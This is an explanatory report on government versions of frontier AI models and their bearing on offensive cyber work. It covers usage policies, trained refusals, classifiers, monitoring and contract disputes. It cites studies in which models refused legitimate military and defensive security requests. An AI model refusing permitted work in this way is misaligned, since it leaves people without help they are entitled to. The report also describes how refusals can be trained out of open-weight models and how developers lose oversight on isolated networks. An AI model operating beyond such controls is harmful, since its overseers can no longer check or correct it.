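# Government versions of frontier AI models with relaxed restrictions, and what they mean for offensive cyber capability

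## What does it mean to relax a model's restrictions for a government?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, restrict what they sell to the public. They forbid some uses in their terms, train the models to decline some requests, and monitor for abuse. Since 2025, several of them have also supplied the US government with government versions, which are models or deployments they have adapted for official customers through training, settings, contract terms or hosting. The first well-known case was Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that, according to Anthropic, "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

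A restriction on a model can be part of the usage policy or contract, the refusals trained into the model, the classifiers around it, or the monitoring of accounts. A developer can loosen any of these for a government and leave the rest alone. The arrangements developers have described publicly do not remove all restrictions at once. Most of the public evidence comes from developers, who seldom publish whole contracts and have commercial reasons to sound both careful and useful.

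### Where a restriction can sit

A usage policy is a developer's written set of rules for what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to enter computer systems without the owner's authorisation, to create malware (software built to damage, spy on or take over a computer) or to design weapons. The policy exempts security testing that the system's owner has authorised. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) introduced the detailed list of forbidden intrusions as the company's models became better at acting on their own.

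The policy also lets Anthropic agree different terms with a government, based on an agency's mission and legal powers. In 2024 Anthropic used such contracts to let selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence with its Claude models, but kept the bans on weapons design and malicious cyber operations. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) sets the same limits. Written rules don't block anything on their own, so they depend on customers obeying them or on someone noticing when they don't.

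Developers train a model to refuse certain requests. Researchers measure this behavior by the refusal rate, the share of a given set of requests that the model refuses. Because the refusals are trained into the model itself, they remain when someone copies the model to another network.

Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that watch requests and answers and block those they judge harmful. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that the company makes its classifiers from Claude models prompted or trained to spot particular violations. A user may be blocked by a classifier or refused by the model itself. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows both happening when someone asks its ordinary model for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. Sometimes the user sees a notice that the system has flagged the chat,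 and at other times the model refuses and offers safer help.

Developers choose which requests their classifiers block. In a post on the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Writing malware is prohibited. Developing an exploit (a means of using a software flaw to break into a system) is high-risk dual use, because attackers and hired testers both do it. Taking malware apart to see how it works is benign. But Anthropic deliberately makes the classifier also block many harmless requests that look a little like harmful ones. The company calls this the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

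Monitoring covers what the developer can see of an account's activity over time and how it responds. Anthropic reserves the right to warn, slow down, suspend or cut off customers it suspects of breaking the rules. Monitoring is slower than a classifier, but it can detect a pattern across many requests that each looked harmless. It also requires records, and some customers pay for the developer to keep none.

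### Loosening one and keeping the others

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified use by the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permits use for "all lawful purposes", with stated limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This standard is looser than a list of banned activities. But OpenAI says it kept its technical safeguards by supplying only models with safety training, running and updating its own classifiers, and keeping security-cleared staff involved.

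OpenAI also claimed in the same post that other laboratories had done the reverse, cutting back technical safeguards in national security work and relying mainly on usage policies. OpenAI was defending a deal that Anthropic had failed to reach, so the claim needs better evidence than the post provides. Still, it describes a coherent arrangement that a laboratory could adopt.

Anthropic does something close to that reverse for security professionals, through a trusted-access programme that gives vetted users cyber capabilities blocked in the public version. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page last updated on 6 October 2026, sets out three tiers with progressively looser safeguards, from defensive work up to authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure. The usage policy "still applies in full" in all three. Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain their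 data, with an exemption for some organisations, so monitoring generally stays in place even though fewer requests are blocked.

Developers can also loosen the refusals they train into a model. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that "lowers the refusal boundary" for security work. It is a cyber-specialised model, meaning one that a developer has trained further for security work, and which may be both more permissive and more skilled than the general model. OpenAI restricted it to vetted users and warned that it might limit access where it could not see how customers used the model.

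According to a 2025 copy of Microsoft's documentation, Azure Government, the company's cloud for US public bodies, lacks some of the usual abuse monitoring for OpenAI models, and the customer has to watch for misuse. But the classifiers that automatically filter content stay on by default.

### Hosting is not permission

Governments also care where a model runs, which announcements tend to confuse with what the model may do. On 31 August 2026, for example, the Defense Department launched ChatGPT Mil on its GenAI.mil platform with accreditation at Impact Level 5 (IL5), a cloud-security standard. The accreditation covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive enough to need specific protection but is not secret, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's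 AI System Options* that a special version of Google's Gemini had already received clearance at the same level.

An accreditation of this kind determines which data officials may put into the system, not which requests the model will answer. A model can therefore move to a more secret network without any change in what it refuses. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) says that the models there keep both model-level and platform-level safeguards, and that the data stays inside the government environment.

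Putting a model on a classified network can shut out its developer, because these government networks are approved for secret information and cut off from the public internet. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models, and no "kill switch" for them, once the Pentagon has deployed them in classified settings, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. An Associated Press account in Newsday adds that the company says it cannot manipulate Claude there either. Anthropic was contesting its designation as a supply chain risk, so it had a strong reason to stress how little control it has. OpenAI's contract shows that a developer can keep some control of a classified deployment if it continues to run the service and has staff with security clearances to do so. In either case the contract still applies and the model keeps its trained refusals, but a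 government may benefit from isolation because nobody outside it would see a breach.

### Why ordinary models refuse official work

A model can rarely verify who wrote the text it receives. A document with secrecy markings might come from an intelligence officer at work or from a leak. A question about the effects of a weapon might come from a soldier or from someone planning a murder. A defender who finds malware on an agency's network has to discuss it in much the same words as the attacker who put it there. If developers train a public model to be cautious about leaks, murder and cyberattacks, it will also refuse some legitimate requests from intelligence officers, soldiers and defenders.

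In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions about weapons and other military topics. Outright refusal rates ranged from 25.8% to 98.2%. US Army veterans wrote the questions, and the researchers, who build military models themselves, had sought out ones likely to be refused.

The best public data on defensive cyber work was published in 2026 but covers models from 2024. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive or uselessly general answers as refusals. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and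 43.8% of those for hardening systems against attack, but none for reading logs, which involves little attack vocabulary.

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which the student mentioned being an authorised defender, against 11.6% of the others. Those two groups could differ in other ways, but the rate also fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed the mention and kept the tasks the same. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat such claims as a trick, since attackers make them too. These percentages don't measure how models behave in late 2026, but the complaint has outlasted the models tested. Some of OpenAI's security partners said that earlier GPT models sometimes refused legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), and OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber partly in response.

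### One request, four versions

In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a US defence agency finds an unknown program on the agency's network and asks a model to explain what it does.

Suppose she first tries a public model. The usage policy allows her request, since she is examining an attack on her own employer's systems. A trained refusal or a classifier could still stop her. How likely this is depends on the developer. Anthropic intends its classifiers to allow the reverse engineering of malware, except for what the safety margin catches, while OpenAI lists malware analysis among the uses for which it vets customers. Monitoring would not block her question, but a series of similar questions might lead the developer to review her account. Her agency may well forbid her to upload the file at all because of where the model is hosted.

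She turns to the unclassified office assistant on GenAI.mil. If the file counts as controlled unclassified information, hosting is no longer a problem, but the model's refusals or any classifiers could still stop her. OpenAI described the product as a tool for summarising policy, drafting procurement papers and similar office work, which gives no reason to expect a special allowance for malware. If the file or the intelligence about it is secret, she cannot use this system, however helpful the model is.

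On a classified network, with a version such as Claude Gov, she can add a secret report on the group she suspects, and the report's markings are less likely to trigger a refusal. Anthropic also claims that these models interpret cybersecurity data better, so the explanation may improve. The company did not promise fewer refusals on attack tools, and a trained refusal could still stop her if she asked the model to rebuild the program and send it back to its makers. The contract could also prohibit this if it keeps Anthropic's published ban on malicious cyber operations. Given what Anthropic told the court, detecting a breach would depend on the agency's own oversight.

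The last version is for authorised attack testing. Both developers already allow malware explanation at a lower tier of access, so the difference appears when she next asks the model to test whether the same attack would work on another of the agency's systems. In OpenAI's own demonstration, GPT-5.5 with ordinary trusted access declined to attack a live target, while the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber broke into the test system. With this version, mostly paperwork and account checks could stop her. Anthropic requires a government testing team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test beforehand, and it prohibits denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier. The most permissive model also may not be available on the most secret network. If the developer offers it only through commercial clouds, she can't give it the secret report.

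### What there is to measure

An offensive cyber operation here means a state's unauthorised entry into another party's systems to spy, disrupt or destroy. The technical steps can be the same as in the analyst's authorised test. The difference is whether the target's owner has agreed, which a model usually cannot check.

To find out what a model could contribute to a cyber operation, evaluators often use a helpful-only version, a test version that the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They may place it in a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defences. The result also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and the ability to act over many steps. OpenAI has noted that sophisticated harnesses get stronger capabilities out of existing models, so two teams using different harnesses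 can report different abilities for the same model.

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with a model than with the best alternative it already has. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A model that found it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift, but one that finds it today gives none because every scanner can do the same. A state's alternatives include its own specialists and private tools, as well as models that anyone can download, and these differ from one country to the next.

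It remains unclear what states with access to these versions can do that their agencies could not already do. It is also unclear which versions assessors should test, because the public model, the cyber-specialised model and the model on a classified network may refuse different requests and may not be equally skilled.

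## Which government versions exist, and what does each one do?

The earliest arrangements changed where a model ran more than what it would do. In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a network cut off from the internet so that US intelligence agencies could use it with secret material. Anthropic reached government customers through Amazon, which hosted the Claude 3 models on its cloud, and through Palantir, a defence software company that brought Claude into classified military work. Claude was for a time the only model from the Defense Department's main AI suppliers used in that work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

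### Claude Gov

Anthropic's Claude Gov appears to be the only government version whose developer has said publicly that the model itself refuses less. National security agencies were already using it when Anthropic announced it in June 2025, and Anthropic limits access to people who work in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* cites a person familiar with the product who said that it can run at the top-secret level.

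The refusals that Anthropic says it reduced concern classified information, not hacking. It also claims that the models understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret complex cybersecurity data better for intelligence analysis.

Interpreting cybersecurity data could mean going through network records to work out who broke into an embassy. A model that does this better might also help an agency plan its own intrusion, since that requires making sense of network data too. But this is an inference from one line of the announcement, and Anthropic described no offensive use.

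Anthropic also says that Claude Gov went through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. But a model that refuses less can get different results on the same tests, and Anthropic gave no refusal rates or cyber scores with the announcement. It also didn't say which public Claude model the Gov versions are based on, so outsiders can't look up that model's results as a substitute.

The Defense Department has since dropped Claude after a dispute over contract terms. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A spokesperson later confirmed that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). That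 statement does not cover national security agencies outside the department, some of which may still use Claude Gov.

Claude for Government has a similar name but serves a different market. Under an agreement of 27 October 2026, Anthropic offers it at a discount to federal, state and local bodies, with environments for sensitive but unclassified work. Anthropic says one state government team used Claude to respond to a ransomware attack in eight minutes instead of the usual two or three days. The figure concerns cyber defence, and nobody has independently verified it, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

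### The prototype agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a task over several steps with software tools. CDAO (2025) named only broad areas such as warfighting, intelligence and business systems. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

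The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information lawsuit. The documents show that the department was paying for prototypes and expertise as well as access to models. The companies agreed to build tools for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", brief officials on how their models performed, and take part in simulated exercises. In return, they could receive test data for defence uses and briefings on military missions and threats.

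The department hoped that this exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in several areas, including cybersecurity. All four contracts contain this language, which is evidence that the department wanted models adapted for cyber work. The evidence is limited because "cybersecurity" could mean defence, offence or both, and the government blacked out the descriptions of products that it later added to the contracts.

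In two of the documents, the department asked OpenAI to minimise how often its models refused military requests. The department and OpenAI told The Intercept that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. The documents suggest that someone in the department wanted the contract to cover trained refusals as well as permitted uses, but they are not evidence that OpenAI supplied a less restricted model.

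xAI advertised custom models most openly. On the day of the awards xAI (2025) offered custom models for national security to "specific customers", together with engineers who hold security clearances. Five months later, in xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), the company promised "government-optimized foundation models" for classified operational work. It did not explain the optimisation. The phrase could cover fewer refusals, but it could equally describe a model that knows more military vocabulary.

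### GenAI.mil

The most widely used government versions are probably the least relevant to offensive cyber operations. GenAI.mil, the Department of War's portal for commercial AI models, opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government were added on 31 August 2026. By then, according to the department, more than 1.7 million of its roughly 3 million personnel had used the portal.

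The additions took longer than planned. In December 2025, officials aimed to add Grok in early 2026, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. OpenAI's version took from February to August, although an OpenAI official had expected to deploy it in early July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The department had also planned to add Claude, but the dispute with Anthropic ended that plan, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

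All three products hold the same IL5 accreditation, but their tools differ somewhat. Gemini can look up documents before it answers and check its answers against Google Search, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). ChatGPT Mil has chat, files, shared projects and custom GPTs, which are copies of the assistant that users set up for specific tasks. Grok has several reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks" for recurring work. One official told Nextgov/FCW that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text.

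Officials describe mostly clerical uses. The Department of War listed planning, policy, logistics and administration for ChatGPT Mil, and its examples for Grok were supply-chain management and market research for procurement staff. A person familiar with uses at OpenAI said that most military work is unclassified and routine (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). The companies have tailored these products to the military, but neither they nor the department have documented any loosening of restrictions on offensive cyber. OpenAI describes its safeguards on the portal as "supporting all lawful uses". These safeguards may allow some requests that the public version would block, but the company gave no example.

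The portal's design may matter as much as its refusals. In September 2026 a US official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil had no API, the connection through which other software can call a model. The official could not build agents there or connect the portal to an email inbox, and estimated that work that takes 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account would take four hours on government systems. This is one person's experience, and it seems to conflict with the department's claim in May that users had already deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents". The department may be counting assistants that users set up inside the portal, while the official may have meant programs that work across other systems.

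That difference matters for serious cyber work because a model needs a harness to run tools and act on the results, and it is hard to attach one to a chat window without an API. Even if ChatGPT Mil refused nothing, users would have to copy its suggestions into other software by hand, and would lose much of what makes recent models useful for long technical tasks.

There is one reported case of military cyber staff using an agent from this family of platforms. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November 2026 that his team had built an agent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. The agent cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The task force builds tools on GenAI.mil, Maven (Palantir's military data system) and another data platform. Neither the model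 nor the kind of workflow is public, so the time saving could have come from writing reports on the army's own networks. The case shows that the tools have reached cyber units, but it provides little evidence about their use in attacks.

### The classified agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The first press release named seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which now owns Grok's developer. Officials added Oracle later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 is the department's standard for classified data in the cloud, and Level 7 covers top-secret and other highly sensitive information.

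The eight signatories were not necessarily each supplying a new model. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and much of what they and Oracle provide is the computing on which other companies' models run. Signing also did not mean that a model was already in use. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight had full authorisation, and the department did not answer its questions. By September, Michael had said that military users of Maven had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and preferred them to Claude, and that they found Grok much faster than both. His remarks do place ChatGPT and Grok in operational systems, though his ranking of the models deserves some caution because he was defending the decision to drop Anthropic.

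Classified networks are also used for plenty of ordinary office work. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, told DefenseScoop that much of the work AI could speed up is printing briefing papers, filling in forms and formatting talking points. A model's approval to handle top-secret material at Level 7 is therefore not evidence that anybody uses it to break into foreign networks.

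OpenAI and Google seem to have accepted different terms on safeguards. OpenAI kept control of its safeguards, supplies its models only through the cloud, and says it is not providing "guardrails off" versions. Its agreement also excludes intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, unless they sign a separate contract, according to CDO Magazine (2026). The exclusion may not cover US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's offensive cyber operations, because it is a combatant command and not an intelligence agency. OpenAI's amended contract of February 2026 allows its engineers to work in combatant commands, according to The Intercept.

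OpenAI's stated limits also leave open whether its models would help with an offensive cyber operation. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company said in July 2026 that its defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. An offensive cyber operation need not involve any of these, in which case the models' help would depend on their trained refusals and classifiers. OpenAI has not published how those behave in the classified service.

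Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Google agreed in April 2026 to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. 9to5Google quoted the clause, under which Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters". If the quoted wording is accurate, the agreement comes closer to loosening technical safeguards than anything OpenAI has announced for its classified work. The clause lets the government ask for changes, but it isn't evidence that Google has made any. "Filters" also suggests classifiers more than retraining, so the model might keep its trained refusals even if Google turned every filter off.

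Nvidia and Reflection AI both work on open-weight models, which the department can inspect and modify for particular defence uses, according to TechSpot. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and when a developer releases them, other people can run the model on their own computers and train it further. Nvidia's agreement centres on its Nemotron models, which it designs for agents that carry out tasks in many steps.

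A government that wants fewer refusals from a closed model has to persuade the developer. If the weights are open, it can run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring, and its own engineers can train some of the refusals away. A licence might forbid some uses, but the developer would have no technical way to enforce it on an isolated network. Michael told CNBC that the department had sought both open and proprietary suppliers to avoid depending on one company. He was talking about security of supply, not refusals, but open weights would give the department control over both.

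How much this adds in practice depends on how good the open models are. Reflection had not released a model when it signed, so the value of its agreement depended on future models. Nemotron already existed, and an agency could have begun to adapt it without announcing anything. An outside assessor could test the published version, but the version in use might differ in both refusals and skill, and Nvidia might not know how.

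### The versions compared

The table covers what was public by late November 2026. "None public" means no use has been publicly documented, which is weak evidence about classified work.

| Version | Customer | Network | What the developer says it relaxes | Known cyber use | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | US national security agencies; the Defense Department has stopped using Anthropic products | Classified, reportedly up to top secret | Refusals on classified information | Reading cybersecurity data for intelligence analysis; no offensive use public | Company statement from Anthropic; an unnamed source for the top-secret level |
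| Claude for Government | Federal, state and local bodies | Sensitive but unclassified | Nothing stated | One claimed ransomware response, with the Claude product not specified | Company claims that Business Today describes as unverified |
| Gemini for Government | Defense Department staff | GenAI.mil, IL5 | Nothing stated | None public for this model | Official release from the Department of War |
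| ChatGPT Mil | Defense Department staff | GenAI.mil, IL5 | Nothing specific; safeguards support "all lawful uses" | None public for this model | Official release from the Department of War; company statement from OpenAI |
| Grok for Government | Defense Department staff | GenAI.mil, IL5 | Nothing stated | None public for this model | Official release from the Department of War |
| OpenAI models for classified work | Defense Department; intelligence agencies need a separate contract | Classified cloud | Terms of use, while OpenAI keeps control of its safeguards | None public on offence | Company statement from OpenAI; redacted contract document obtained by The Intercept |
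| Gemini for classified work | Defense Department | Classified; IL6 and IL7 planned | Google reportedly agreed to adjust safety settings and filters on request | None public | Press reports by Axios and 9to5Google, partly from unnamed sources |
| Grok models for classified work | Defense Department, including Maven users | Classified; IL6 and IL7 planned | "Government-optimized", without explanation | None public | Company statement from xAI; an official's remarks to Vincent |
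| Nvidia's Nemotron and future Reflection models | Defense Department | IL6 and IL7 planned | No specific loosening stated; open weights let the customer change the model | None public | Official release from the Department of War; press report by TechSpot |

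## Who decides what these models may be used for, and who can check?

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services. The term lets the department use a model for anything US law allows, including uses the supplier's own rules forbid. Anthropic would not accept it without two exceptions, and the dispute led to two court cases.

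The court cases have revealed more about the terms on Claude Gov than either side had announced. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed as undisputed that, by January 2026, the usage policy Anthropic applied to Defense Department work permitted offensive cyber operations.

### How much say a supplier should have

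Military officials want to use commercial AI however they see fit within US law and regard extra company rules as unnecessary, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. Hegseth framed the issue as a matter of control when he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He told Amodei that the department could choose other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power over" it.

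Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, made a more practical objection in a November CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argued that the department's supply chain is made up of weapons developers, so a product they can't use to develop weapons is a risk to it. He had raised a more immediate worry in the memorandum that justified the break with Anthropic, after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the executive's questions raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. If it did, a commander might lose a tool halfway through an operation.

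In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he refused to allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved, because he thought current models were too unreliable. He offered to work with the department on improving reliability.

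Amodei also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that the law has not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei accepted that some of the uses he was ruling out might be legal, so his refusal went beyond a product warning. The talks broke down on this point. According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which draws on the New York Times and the Atlantic, Anthropic offered its models to the National Security Agency (NSA) for classified material under foreign-intelligence surveillance law, in return for a binding promise that commercial data on Americans would be off limits. The department refused.

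Neither exclusion concerns hacking foreign networks. Michael complained in November that Anthropic also rules out battlefield management and weapons development, but according to the California court, the company had agreed to drop most of its restrictions and insisted on keeping only two. He may have been thinking of older terms. The two sides therefore had little to disagree about on offensive cyber work. An "any lawful use" term would still have changed who decides doubtful cases, because government lawyers would judge whether an operation was lawful and the company would have no rule of its own under which to object.

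### What Anthropic allowed and what it published

Anthropic's public account of its terms is hard to reconcile with the court's account. On its page of exceptions, dated 16 March 2026, Anthropic keeps the ban on "malicious cyber operations" even for agencies that it allows to analyse foreign intelligence. Before loosening any terms, Anthropic considers, among other things, how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under and whether the agency will keep talking to the company.

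The exception also covers only models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a low level on Anthropic's scale of safety requirements. As written, it would not apply to more dangerous models, which Anthropic places at higher levels.

Less than three weeks before the date on that page, Amodei had listed "cyber operations" among the tasks for which the department and other national security agencies were using Claude. He may have meant defending networks. But according to Judge Lin's description of the policy, the companies through which the department obtained Claude had agreed to terms that allowed offensive cyber operations, as well as foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection.

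Anthropic may not count a lawful state operation as "malicious", in which case the published ban means little for government customers. Or the page might describe the limits that remained for other agencies after the department began removing Claude in March, although Anthropic had announced the same limits in 2024. It seems most likely that the department had its own, broader policy, which Anthropic did not publish. The court refers to a policy specific to the department, and The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific policy. Anyone relying on the public page would have misjudged what the military could do with Claude.

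Neither Amodei's statement nor the court's shows that anyone used Claude to break into a foreign network. Amodei described uses of Claude but did not mention offensive operations, and the court described only what was permitted. It is also unclear which Claude models the broader policy covered and whether they would have complied with such requests.

A model can still refuse a task that its contract permits. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using a commercial version of Claude that refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The only reduction in refusals that Anthropic has announced for Claude Gov concerns classified information, so Claude Gov might have refused some cyber operations that its terms allowed.

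### OpenAI's middle course

OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI kept its technical safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman negotiated the right to build them in, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*, which cites the New York Times and Axios. OpenAI supplies the models only through the cloud, which keeps them off computers in the field, such as those inside an autonomous weapon. Altman asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

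OpenAI's principles are somewhat looser than Anthropic's. Altman wrote of "human responsibility" for the use of force, whereas Anthropic had asked for human oversight. As The Decoder points out, an organisation can assign responsibility afterwards to someone who had no chance to intervene.

Under this arrangement, an official may ask the model for anything lawful, but the model or a classifier may still decline. It is unclear from OpenAI's published account who prevails if government lawyers consider a request lawful and OpenAI's classifier blocks it. This is the important case for offensive cyber operations, which OpenAI's stated limits don't rule out. If the department tolerates such refusals, OpenAI keeps much of the influence that Anthropic lost, but otherwise the safeguards may last only until the first serious disagreement.

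Google has reportedly conceded more in advance by agreeing to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. It is not publicly known whether Google could refuse a particular change.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The department also sought fewer refusals from OpenAI, in documents that both parties now call drafts. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in document P00003, which expanded OpenAI's July 2025 prototype agreement. The document covered testing, evaluating and improving specialised models for national security work, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*.

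OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, told Biddle that the company had rejected the clause and never agreed to it. The released documents do not fit this account very well. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. In a separate document that both parties signed on 6 February, OpenAI apparently agreed to an expanded version of P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the records lawsuit confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Michael, suggested there had been some confusion between the released records and the actual contract.

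TechRadar reports that a department representative later said the phrase is not in any active contract. This denial is narrower than OpenAI's, because it would still be true if the clause had been in force for a few weeks in February and a later amendment had removed it. But nobody has produced evidence that this happened, and the department could well have released a draft by mistake. The full contract would probably settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it.

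It is also unclear what the department meant by the phrase. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told reporters that it likely refers to "little or no safeguards". It could also reflect a more ordinary complaint that public models refuse many legitimate questions about weapons, which military staff often ask. The published wording does not show whether the department had cyberattacks in mind.

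### The supply chain designation

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. In early March his department formalized the designation under two laws, which is why reports of the outcome seem to contradict each other.

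Judge Lin set aside one designation on 27 August. It rested on a defence procurement law, and she ruled that Anthropic did not meet that law's definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition. The majority held that it covers anyone who might manipulate how a product works, whatever their motive. The Intercept's statement in early September that a judge had overturned the decision and Michael's claim in November that an appeals court had confirmed it were both partly right, because each described the ruling on one of the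 two designations.

The Washington ruling is the one with practical effect. It lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using Anthropic products in Pentagon work, but it does not bar those products from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the judges had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's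 Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The department took some time to stop using Claude. Its removal order of 6 March allowed up to 180 days. US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. A spokesperson has since said that the department no longer uses Anthropic products. When CNBC asked Michael about this in November, he said more narrowly that the department doesn't use Claude for war activities, supply chain activities or the things that Anthropic refuses to do.

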